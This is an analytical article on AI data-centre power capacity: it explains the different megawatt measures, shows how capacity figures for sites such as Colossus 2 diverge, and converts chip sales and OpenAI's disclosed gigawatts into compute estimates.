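# Power Capacity as a Limit on AI Compute Growth, and Its Use in Forecasts

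## What a megawatt of data-centre capacity measures

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. The AI industry and AI forecasters usually state its size in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW), which are units of electrical power. Every AI chip needs electricity to run, so the available power limits how many chips can run at once. Forecasters also use power capacity to estimate how much physical plant a given amount of chip spending requires, or to ask whether a growth rate can last. However, "a megawatt of capacity" has no single meaning, and two correct figures for the same site can differ by a factor of two.

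These chips are accelerators, which are processors built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They perform trillions of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, each second. Training fits a model to large amounts of data, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference, which is running a finished model to answer a request, takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per response. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often convert a mix of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to the research organisation's public database of large AI data centres, defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision.

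### Power, energy and average draw

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A machine that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. Dividing a year's energy use by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* does this for Seattle, which uses about 9 million MWh a year, or about 1 GW on average. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* puts the energy used by US data centres in 2023 at 176 million MWh, which works out to an average of about 20 GW.

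Capacity is the most power a site can draw, and average draw is lower. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres typically consume 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A 100 MW site would use 876,000 MWh a year at full capacity, and between 526,000 and 701,000 MWh at 60–80%. Capacity is the right measure of how many chips can run at once, since the supply has to cover the peak. Fuel use, emissions and electricity bills depend on average draw. Even careful sources can describe capacity as if it were actual draw. Epoch's database describes its largest site as "drawing" 1,246 MW, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* defines the same kind of figure as the power a facility can draw.

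Battery figures can cause a similar confusion. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), reported 3.3 gigawatt-hours of batteries for a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, enough to supply the whole city for two hours. This is a quantity of energy, which would carry a 1 GW load for a little over three hours. It helps with a short gap in supply but doesn't increase the load the site can sustain all year.

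### From the grid connection to the chip

A large site gets electricity from the grid over high-voltage lines, from a power plant on or near the site, or from both. Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Most sites also keep diesel generators for outages. Contracted grid power is the amount a utility has agreed to deliver, and generating capacity is the most that the on-site plant can produce. Either number can differ from the site's load, because a developer may contract for power years before needing it, install spare turbines, or run for a time with almost no grid supply.

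Substations and transformers then lower the voltage. In a talk quoted by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, Elon Musk said it drops from 100–300 kilovolts at the utility to six volts. Each conversion loses some power as heat. The rest goes to racks of servers. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre built for other work. Liquid coolant carries the heat to outdoor chillers or cooling towers, and this equipment also needs power.

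A data centre's capacity in megawatts can be measured at four stages. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site. IT power covers the servers, network switches and management machines, but not cooling, lighting or electrical losses. Server power covers the servers alone. The narrowest measure adds up the thermal design power (TDP) of all the accelerators, which is the maximum sustained power each chip is designed to draw.

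Epoch AI estimates that in data centres with Nvidia's GB200 systems, server power is 1.53 times the GPUs' combined rated power, IT power is 1.14 times server power, and facility power is 1.4 times IT power. Facility power is therefore 2.44 times the GPUs' rated power. Of 100 MW of facility power, roughly 41 MW go to the GPUs, 22 MW to the rest of the servers, 9 MW to other IT equipment, and 29 MW to cooling, lighting and losses. Mistaking 1 GW of facility power for 1 GW of GPU power would overstate the number of GPUs by a factor of about 2.4. These ratios come mostly from reference designs, and will differ at sites with other hardware or cooling systems.

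The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and it is calculated in two ways. Operators usually report an average, dividing the energy used by the whole facility over some period by the energy used by its IT equipment. Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* gives an average of 2.5 for 2007 and 1.58 for 2023, and Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025. For sizing a site, Epoch uses peak PUE, which is facility capacity divided by IT capacity. Epoch expects this to be slightly higher than the average because cooling works hardest on hot days. Its default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. If Epoch's default is right, a planner who sized Google's grid connections using the 1.09 average would be about 9% short at the peak.

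### One site, several counts

The Memphis data centre with the batteries is Colossus 2, which Musk's AI company xAI built and SpaceX now owns. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its IT power at 946 MW in June 2026. SpaceX's S-1, the prospectus for its share offering, lists three blocks of processors with about 210, 220 and "over 400" megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean server power. These add up to 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 MW, so the estimate appears to be the company's own figure plus an allowance for networking. Epoch also checked the estimate against outside evidence and found that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the generators about 900 MW. Both figures are somewhat lower than the estimate but well within Epoch's stated margin, which is a factor of 1.4 either way in 80% of cases.

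Running Epoch's ratios inwards and outwards from the 830 MW gives a set of counts for the same equipment in the same month.

| What the megawatts count | MW, June 2026 | Derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Summed chip ratings | about 540 | server power ÷ 1.53 |
| Server power | about 830 | SpaceX's filing, as Epoch AI reads it |
| IT power | 946 | server power × 1.14 |
| Facility power | about 1,320 | IT power × 1.4 |
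| Average draw of the facility | about 790–1,060 | 60–80% of facility power |

The facility figure is the least certain of these because it assumes a default peak PUE. With a peak PUE of 1.2, it would be 1,135 MW.

SpaceX has since published a figure under yet another label. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, reports that the company's quarterly filing gives "nameplate compute draw", defined as installed GPUs multiplied by their power draw. The figure, which The Decoder also takes from the filing, is 1.4 GW for the whole fleet at the end of June 2026. The definition suggests a sum of chip ratings, but Epoch's estimates of IT power for Colossus 2 and its older neighbour Colossus 1 total 1,286 MW, which would imply only about 740 MW of chip ratings. Either SpaceX had installed almost twice as many chips as Epoch counted or, more plausibly, its "power draw" per GPU includes a share of the surrounding equipment.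 Capacity figures often have no label at all. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, it gave the capacity as more than 300 MW without saying what kind of power this was, and Epoch AI noted that it was "presumably IT power".

Colossus 2's power supply gives a different series of figures. Memphis's municipal utility, MLGW (2025), reported in May 2025 that xAI had first asked for 260 MW of grid power, that the two had since discussed anything from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, and that xAI had not made a final request. In July MLGW was supplying about 0.5 MW to the address and nothing to the supercomputer. Yet Epoch estimates that by October the site had 239 MW of IT power, with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* reports 27 of these turbines, able to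 generate up to 495 MW. The state then permitted 41 turbines totalling 1.2 GW, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. By the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's*, the campus had 89 turbines totalling about 2.5 GW, though emissions rules will eventually limit the company to running about 1.24 GW.

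The grid connection came last. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that the regional power company has connected the site. Musk said this would bring almost a gigawatt of additional power. The power company confirmed neither that figure nor how much power was available immediately, so contracted grid power remains the only measure of Colossus 2's capacity that outsiders cannot determine.

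### Announced, under construction, energised

Differences in scope can change a capacity figure by a factor of about two, and differences in timing can change it by more. Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk presented Colossus 2 as running at 1 GW, with 1.5 GW to follow by April. Epoch's record lists 239 MW of IT power for January and 490 MW for April. Differences in definition don't explain the gap, since 239 MW of IT power corresponds to only about 335 MW of facility power.

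Energised capacity has power connected and can run equipment now. Capacity under construction has a site, permits and perhaps a finished shell. Announced capacity may exist only in a press release. Large campuses come online building by building, but companies often quote the final total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies as a source of confusion. In November 2025, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1 GW of facility power by February 2026, but the site appears to have done so between April and June. SemiAnalysis notes a further delay, because a data centre becomes operational before the GPUs inside it do.

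Projected capacity is also sometimes reported as current capacity. Heffernan lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana as having 1,632 MW "live", citing Epoch's database through an intermediary, but in Epoch's own ranking that figure is the projection for 2028. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, lists Colossus 2 as operating with a capacity of 1,563 MW, without specifying whether this is IT or facility power. The figure is close to the 1,531 MW of IT power that Epoch projects for early 2027, but it could equally be current facility power.

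An estimate can also be out of date when it is published. Epoch's ranking of November 6, 2026 still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, in second place behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic and was listed at 1,037 MW. The Colossus 2 figure dated from June and was based on about 440,000 processors, although Musk had claimed 550,000 in operation by late September. A later edition of the database raised the site to 1,246 MW and put it back in first place, but the site may have added far less than 300 MW between the two editions.

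### Stock and yearly additions

A gigawatt figure can describe the total capacity in place on a given day (a stock) or the capacity that came online during a year (a flow). Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including overheads. This is a stock of chips sold, some of which may not yet have been installed. SpaceX's nameplate draw rose from 0.4 GW in mid-2025 to 1.4 GW in mid-2026, so it added 1 GW over the year.

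Total capacity and capacity added in a year are easy to confuse. On SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call, Musk said that the company would finish 2026 with more than 2 GW, and that capacity at the end of 2027 should be closer to 10 GW than 5 GW. This implies building perhaps 5 to 8 GW in 2027. Tom's Hardware later reported that he was highly confident of building 10 GW in 2027 alone, on top of an existing 3 GW, for a total of 13 GW. Both claims could be shortened to "10 GW in 2027", although the first is about total capacity and the second is about added capacity.

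The effect of a power limit on a forecast depends on whether each refers to the stock of capacity or to yearly additions. Suppose the stock starts the year at 30 GW and is on course to double, which is roughly the yearly pace Ostrovsky gives for data-centre power. Doubling requires 30 GW of additions that year. If the grid and the turbine makers can support only 15 GW, additions are half what they would have been, while the stock ends the year at 45 GW instead of 60 GW, a quarter lower. If additions stay limited to 15 GW a year, the stock grows by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second. If the stock itself is limited to 45 GW, it also grows by 50% in the first year but then stops growing.

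### From dollars to computing power

Forecasters use these quantities to convert spending into computing capacity. They estimate how many accelerators the money buys, then multiply that number by the power rating of each and the overhead factor to get facility power in megawatts. They multiply facility power by the operations per second delivered per watt to get total operations per second, which they then restate in H100-equivalents.

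For Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch publishes figures for three of these points: $35.8 billion, 946 MW of IT power and 1.112 million H100-equivalents. The three figures are not independent observations, because Epoch's model calculates capital cost from IT power at a flat rate of about $38 billion per gigawatt, and the computing power is derived from the processor counts in SpaceX's filing. The calculation can also start from an announced number of gigawatts and estimate how many chips they could power and what those chips would cost. This requires knowing whether the announcement refers to IT power or facility power, because Epoch's typical cost for a gigawatt of facility power is lower, at about $30 billion.

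## Converting chips into megawatts

One multiplication gives the electricity that a stock of AI chips needs:

number of chips × power rating × overhead factor = facility power

The power rating is the TDP of a single accelerator. The overhead factor is facility power divided by the summed ratings of the accelerators, so it accounts for the power used by everything else on the site, from server CPUs to chillers. For example, 100,000 H100s rated at 700 W each total 70 MW. An overhead factor of 2.44, derived from Epoch's ratios for GB200 systems, brings the site to about 171 MW. For a mix of chips, the forecaster does this calculation for each type and adds the results.

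### The 30 GW estimate

In January 2026, Epoch AI applied the formula to the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold since 2022. With an overhead factor of 2.5, running all of them at once would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State.

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates most of them from revenue. Nvidia reported $111 billion of revenue from AI computing between February and October 2025. Epoch uses Nvidia's remarks on earnings calls to split each quarter's revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by its estimated price, which is $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 GPU in a GB200 system. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch divides Broadcom's AI revenue by a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The figures for Amazon and Huawei are based on company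 remarks and outside analysis. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the resulting 90% ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The totals below are sums of the quarterly figures that Epoch AI published in late January 2026. The figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start in 2024.

| Maker | Chips sold by end of 2025 | Summed chip ratings | With an overhead factor of 2.5 |
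|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 million | 7.3 GW | 18.3 GW |
| Google | 5.7 million | 1.9 GW | 4.8 GW |
| Amazon | 3.5 million | 1.3 GW | 3.1 GW |
| Huawei | 1.3 million | 0.7 GW | 1.7 GW |
| AMD | 0.8 million | 0.6 GW | 1.6 GW |
| All five | 20.7 million | 11.8 GW | about 30 GW |

Google made more than a quarter of these chips, but its chips account for only a sixth of the power. Its most common model, the TPU v5e, is rated at 225 W, compared with 1,400 W for Nvidia's B300. A chip count is therefore of little use for estimating power unless it is broken down by model.

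Some of the power ratings are missing or uncertain. Epoch has no rating for about a million older Amazon chips, so those chips add nothing to the total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a separate dataset on GPU clusters, says that Epoch found no published rating for some custom chips, such as Google's TPU v5p. The sales data list that chip at 540 W, which is presumably an estimate.

Data for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete. Nvidia's figures stop on October 26, Google's stop on November 2, and AMD has none for the quarter. Epoch AI filled the gap by assuming each company kept growing at its average rate since early 2024, but the table above reaches about 30 GW without this extrapolation. If the three companies had merely repeated their third-quarter sales, the total would be about 32.5 GW, so either Epoch rounded down or its estimate used slightly lower counts than the late-January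 data.

Two company disclosures also affect the total, but their effects nearly cancel out. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, whereas Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million. Epoch has since adopted Amazon's number, which would take about 1.4 GW off the total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped the equivalent of 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch's model gives 2.54 million, and the difference would add about 1.5 GW. The total excludes chips from smaller makers such as Intel, Groq and Cerebras, as well as Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips. Epoch thinks all the chips it leaves out make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

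Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* said that almost the same set of chips would draw over 10 GW before the overheads of servers and data centres. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported this as the power the hardware "collectively requires". Epoch published the 30 GW figure eight days after the sales data came out, so anyone who saw both numbers without their definitions could have concluded that AI's power needs had tripled in about a week.

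Epoch doesn't appear to have published a newer total. In July 2026 Ostrovsky wrote only that AI computing uses "tens of gigawatts", and still compared it to New York State. The true figure must now be well above 30 GW, since sales have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about as many as in the same quarter of 2025, when the average rating was only about 420 W. If the new chips have the 960 W rating of the TPU v7, that quarter's shipments would need about 1.9 GW of facility power.

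### What goes into the overhead factor

The 2.5 is rounded up from 2.44, the product of the three ratios that Epoch AI published in December 2025 for a GB200 data centre running at its peak. The server ratio of 1.53, which allows for CPUs, storage and the links between chips, comes from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. The 1.14 for other IT equipment comes from Nvidia's reference design for clusters of these racks.

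The peak PUE of 1.4 is the average of two outside estimates: 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, for data centres over 30 MW, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for AI data centres with several types of Nvidia chip. This seems to be the least certain part of the calculation. Cooling makes up much of the overhead, and Epoch notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by a factor of two.

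Blackwell GPUs, the generation inside GB200 systems, make up only about a quarter of the rated power in the sales data, but Epoch applies the same overhead factor to H100s, TPUs and every other chip in its total. The factor is therefore worth comparing with others.

For its GPU cluster dataset, Epoch AI multiplies chip power ratings by 1.82, a factor taken from the specifications of Nvidia's DGX H100 server, and then by 1.14, the average PUE for AI data centres in 2023. w.media's *Measuring AI's power appetite 'bottom-up'* describes a paper that adds at least 79% to the chip ratings for the rest of the system and uses a PUE of 1.2. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* starts with a 400 MW data centre and calculates how many GB200 racks it can power. It divides the 400 MW by a PUE of 1.11, subtracts 48 MW for standard CPUs and storage, and divides the remaining 312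 MW by 145 kW per rack. The result is 2,154 racks, or about 155,000 GPUs, which implies an overhead factor of 2.15. Epoch's factor of 2.44 would allow about 137,000 GPUs on the same site.

The last column of this table applies each factor to 12 GW of chip ratings, which is Epoch's 30 GW divided by 2.5.

| Basis | Servers and other IT | PUE | Overhead factor | Facility power for 12 GW of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
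| Epoch AI, GB200 sites | 1.74 | 1.4 (peak) | 2.44 | 29 GW |
| The same, with Epoch's peak PUE for large cloud companies | 1.74 | 1.2 (peak) | 2.09 | 25 GW |
| w.media | 1.79 | 1.2 | 2.15 | 26 GW |
| ChinaTalk | 1.94 | 1.11 (average) | 2.15 | 26 GW |
| Epoch AI, GPU clusters | 1.82 | 1.14 (average) | 2.07 | 25 GW |

The estimates are fairly close for the servers but differ more for the building. ChinaTalk's PUE and the one in Epoch's cluster dataset are averages over time, so they are somewhat too low for estimating a site's peak power. But 1.4 is probably too high for Google, Amazon and other large cloud companies, since Epoch's own default for them is 1.2. These companies hold a large share of the chips, so I would put the best factor for the world total between 2.1 and 2.4, and the total for these chips at 25 to 29 GW.

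Estimates of how sites divide their electricity point to somewhat lower factors. According to Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, GPUs can take 50–60% of the energy at the largest cloud companies' data centres, which would mean a factor of 1.7 to 2.0. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* estimates that whole servers take about 75% of the energy at large AI-optimised sites, while Epoch's ratios imply 63%. Ritchie and Brookings both describe energy use over time, when cooling takes a smaller share than at the peak, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

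The factor can also be too low. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips and consumes nearly 600 kW, according to ChinaTalk. This is about 1,560 W per chip before cooling, or 2.2 times the chip's 700 W rating, compared with 1.5 times for a GB200 rack. Huawei's share of the world total is too small for this to affect a global estimate much, but it would matter in an estimate for China.

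### Checking the factor on a single GPU

With a factor of 2.44, an H100 rated at 700 W needs about 1,700 W of facility power. Server specifications support this. ChinaTalk gives a maximum of 10.2 kW for the DGX H200, a server with eight 700 W GPUs, and adds 380 W for network switches, for a total of about 1,320 W per GPU. A peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 raises that to between 1,590 and 1,850 W.

For a Blackwell GPU rated at 1,200 W, the 2.5 multiplier gives 3 kW, which is reasonable for a site with a peak PUE of 1.4. A 72-GPU rack that draws 120 kW uses only about 1.7 kW per GPU, but that figure leaves out the switches between racks, the cooling plant and the electrical losses. Multiplying by Epoch's ratios for these (1.14 and 1.4) gives 2.7 kW. The rack may also draw more than 120 kW, since Epoch's server ratio implies 132 kW and ChinaTalk uses 145 kW. With the same ratios, those figures give 2.9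 and 3.2 kW per GPU. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the three rack figures give 2.3 to 2.8 kW.

So 1.7 kW can be correct both for an H100 with its share of the whole site and for a Blackwell GPU with its share of the rack alone. Confusing the two would make 1 GW of facility power seem to support 588,000 Blackwell GPUs, when it supports about 333,000 at 3 kW each.

### Chips sold and chips running

The 30 GW figure is the power the chips would need if all of them were installed and running at their rated maximum. At the end of 2025, many weren't installed. Epoch intends its sales data to count chips when they are ready for installation, and Nvidia may book revenue even earlier, when it sells to a server manufacturer that hasn't yet built and delivered the machines. Installation then takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that about three months passed between receiving hardware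 and earning money from it, though by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how much the delay between selling a chip and running it could matter. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running by then. With a two-quarter lag, the number falls to 12 million. Epoch treats the one-quarter lag as a reference case and doesn't claim to know the true delay.

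Applying the same lags reduces power by a smaller share than computing power, because the newest chips, which the lags leave out, deliver more computing power per watt. With the 2.5 multiplier, chips sold by the end of September 2025 would need about 27 GW, and those sold by the end of June about 22 GW. The 22 GW figure is close to the 21 GW of AI data-centre capacity that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) forecast for 2025, although the two counts may differ in scope.

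The lag matters so much because sales are growing quickly, and the most recent quarter is therefore always a large share of all chips sold so far. If sales were flat, the chips left out by a one-quarter delay would soon be a small share of the total.

Retirements matter much less, at least for now. Epoch doesn't subtract chips that owners have taken out of service, and it estimates that chips typically last three to six years. Even if every chip had lasted exactly three years, only those from 2022 would have been retired by the end of 2025, and they account for about 0.9 GW of the 30 GW, overhead included. The count also omits chips from before 2022, some of which may still be running.

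Working chips also draw less than their rated power most of the time. ChinaTalk assumes average utilisation of 80% for training and 40% for inference, and uses 60% overall. Epoch does not adjust its 30 GW figure for this, because the figure measures capacity rather than average draw.

The paper that w.media describes does include such a discount, and its result is far below Epoch's 30 GW. It starts with up to 12 GW of system power, applies 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, and arrives at an effective draw of 5.3 to 9.4 GW in 2025. The discount and the lower overhead explain part of the difference. The rest comes from a smaller stock of hardware, since 12 GW of systems implies only about 6.7 GW of chip ratings, against 11.8 GW in Epoch's data. The paper derives its stock from the AI chip packaging capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If TSMC doubled that capacity again in 2025, as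 it planned, the chips alone could reach 12.8 GW, close to Epoch's count.

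## Converting megawatts into computing power

Dividing a site's facility power by the overhead factor gives the combined power rating of the chips it can run. Three more terms turn this into the total computation of a training run:

facility power ÷ overhead factor × compute per watt × share of peak achieved × seconds = total FLOP

Compute per watt is a chip's peak speed divided by its power rating. It depends on number precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The share of peak speed that chips reach accounts for the time they spend waiting for data or for one another. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes SemiAnalysis as saying peak speeds are "almost never reached in real-world workloads".

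A facility with 1 GW of power can run about 590,000 H100s at 1.7 kW each. Each H100 has an 8-bit peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. According to Baseten, a company that runs AI models for its customers, peak speed generally doubles each time precision is halved, so the 16-bit peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. If a training run on all of them achieves 35% of the 16-bit peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it uses about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 18 times as much as a recent frontier training run.

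The same gigawatt can power only about 340,000 of the Blackwell GPUs used in GB200 systems, each rated at 1,200 W. But each GPU is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 at the same precision, so the run comes to about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles the total for either chip, provided the run still achieves 35% of the higher peak.

| 1 GW of facility power for 100 days at 35% of peak | 16-bit | 8-bit |
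|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |
| GB200 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |

Going from 16-bit H100s to 8-bit GB200s triples the computation per megawatt, with a factor of 1.5 coming from the better chip and a factor of 2 from the lower precision. Developers can't count on repeating that second gain, since each further halving leaves fewer bits to work with, and Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs already use 8-bit numbers. The share of peak also has to match the precision, because 35% of the 16-bit peak is the same speed as 17.5% of the 8-bit peak.

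### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has published its total computing capacity over several years in units of power. It reported 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents. The last column below gives the ratio of the two measures.

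| End of | Disclosed power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1.9 kW |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1.6 kW |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1.1 kW |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch converts OpenAI's power capacity into numbers of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch assumes that the capacity OpenAI adds each year has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow for installation. Epoch weights the mix by power. Suppose Nvidia sells a million H100s that need 1,500 W of IT power each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 W each. H100s then account for 60% of the chips' total power, so if OpenAI adds 100 MW, Epoch assigns 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, which is enough for 40,000 chips of each kind.

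Epoch AI estimates IT power per GPU by dividing the power of a standard server by the number of GPUs in it, then multiplying by 1.14 to account for networking and other IT equipment. This gives 1,453 W for an H100 and 2,090 W for a GB200 GPU. Since the GB200 GPU is 2.53 times as fast as an H100, it needs about 830 W per H100-equivalent. An A100 needs about 930 W but has less than a third of an H100's speed, so it needs about 2.9 kW per H100-equivalent.

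The fall from 1.9 to 1.1 kW therefore reflects a changing mix of chips. A fleet that split its power about equally between A100s and H100s would average 1.9 kW. In 2024 OpenAI added 0.4 GW and 283,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4 kW each, which is close to the figure for the H100 alone. In 2025 it added 1.3 GW and 1.36 million H100-equivalents, or slightly under 1 kW each. Epoch AI models the fleet at the end of that year as having about 1.5 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every Blackwell, excluding A100s. In that mix, Blackwells make up 40% of the chips, use half the power and provide 63% of the computing power.

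Over the two years, OpenAI's power capacity grew by a factor of 9.5 and its computing power by a factor of 17, or about 3.1× and 4.1× a year. Compute per watt therefore rose by about a third a year. The fleet's average improved this quickly partly because the fleet was growing so fast. Two-thirds of the capacity at the end of 2025 was less than a year old, so older chips did little to hold the average down.

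These growth rates are uncertain because OpenAI appears to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW. Its 0.2 GW could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and its 0.6 GW anything from 0.55 to 0.65 GW, so its power could have grown anywhere from 2.2× to 4.3× in 2024. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart to recover more precise numbers, but the heights matched the rounded labels. Epoch's model also gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power. If it meant facility power, the estimate for the end of 2025 drops from 1.74 million to just over 1 million H100-equivalents. The 90% interval, which accounts for these and other uncertainties, is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

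OpenAI's spending provides a check that doesn't depend on the power figures. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. From this and the hourly price of renting a GPU, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, 6% below the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew 3.2× in 2025 by the spending method, rather than 4.5×. Epoch prefers the power method because it requires fewer assumptions, and the error ranges overlap, but the claim that OpenAI's computing power quadruples every year depends on using the power method.

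A megawatt can also yield less computing power at one company than at another. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, a figure Epoch AI treats with caution because it comes from a competitor. Epoch estimates that about half of that power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 977 for the rest of the fleet. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate of Anthropic's computing power by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

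### How fast compute per watt improves

According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year. The table below compares several chips at the same precision, using figures derived from Epoch AI's server data and manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power |
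|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | about 340 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. Compute per megawatt rose by a factor of about 3.6 in that time, or about 33% a year. This is slightly below the 40% trend. It matches the rate in OpenAI's fleet, as expected, because Epoch built its OpenAI estimate from the same chips.

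Some of the gain comes from the server rather than the chip. A GB200 GPU is 1.5 times as efficient as an H100 per watt of chip rating, but 1.76 times as efficient per watt of IT power, because an H100 server draws 1.82 W for every watt of GPU rating and a GB200 server draws 1.53 W. The training-run comparison above used the same overhead factor for both, so it understates the newer system's advantage. With its own server power and a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, an H100 needs 1.74 to 2.03 kW of facility power. A gigawatt could then power 490,000 to 570,000 H100s, and the 16-bit run would total 1.5 to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

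Newer hardware doesn't always provide more compute per megawatt. The GB300 has the same peak 8-bit performance as the GB200 but uses 6% more power. Google's latest chips appear to do better than either. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the roughly 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 have the computing power of 2 million H100s. If they are all rated at 960 W, like the TPU v7, and Epoch's usual allowance for servers and networking applies, they provide around 1,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power.

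Longer trends are harder to interpret because chipmakers have changed number formats. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on a GPU's specialised matrix units is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A trend line that starts with 32-bit speeds and ends with 8-bit speeds therefore combines years of engineering improvements with a few large gains from switching to lower precision, and only the engineering improvements give much basis for extrapolation.

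### The largest single sites

Epoch AI's data on individual data centres offer another way to estimate the trend. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. In September, it reported that the record for IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an improvement in compute per watt of about 1.4× a year, in line with the 40% trend.

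The two periods start at about the same time but end at different times. The last point in the compute trend is from late May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio held the record with 760,000 H100-equivalents. The power analysis came out three months later, after Colossus 2 had moved well ahead. Epoch AI expected two more records by the start of July, the second of them Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Adding both raises the compute trend only from 3.3× to about 3.4× a year, and the ratio stays between 1.4 and 1.5.

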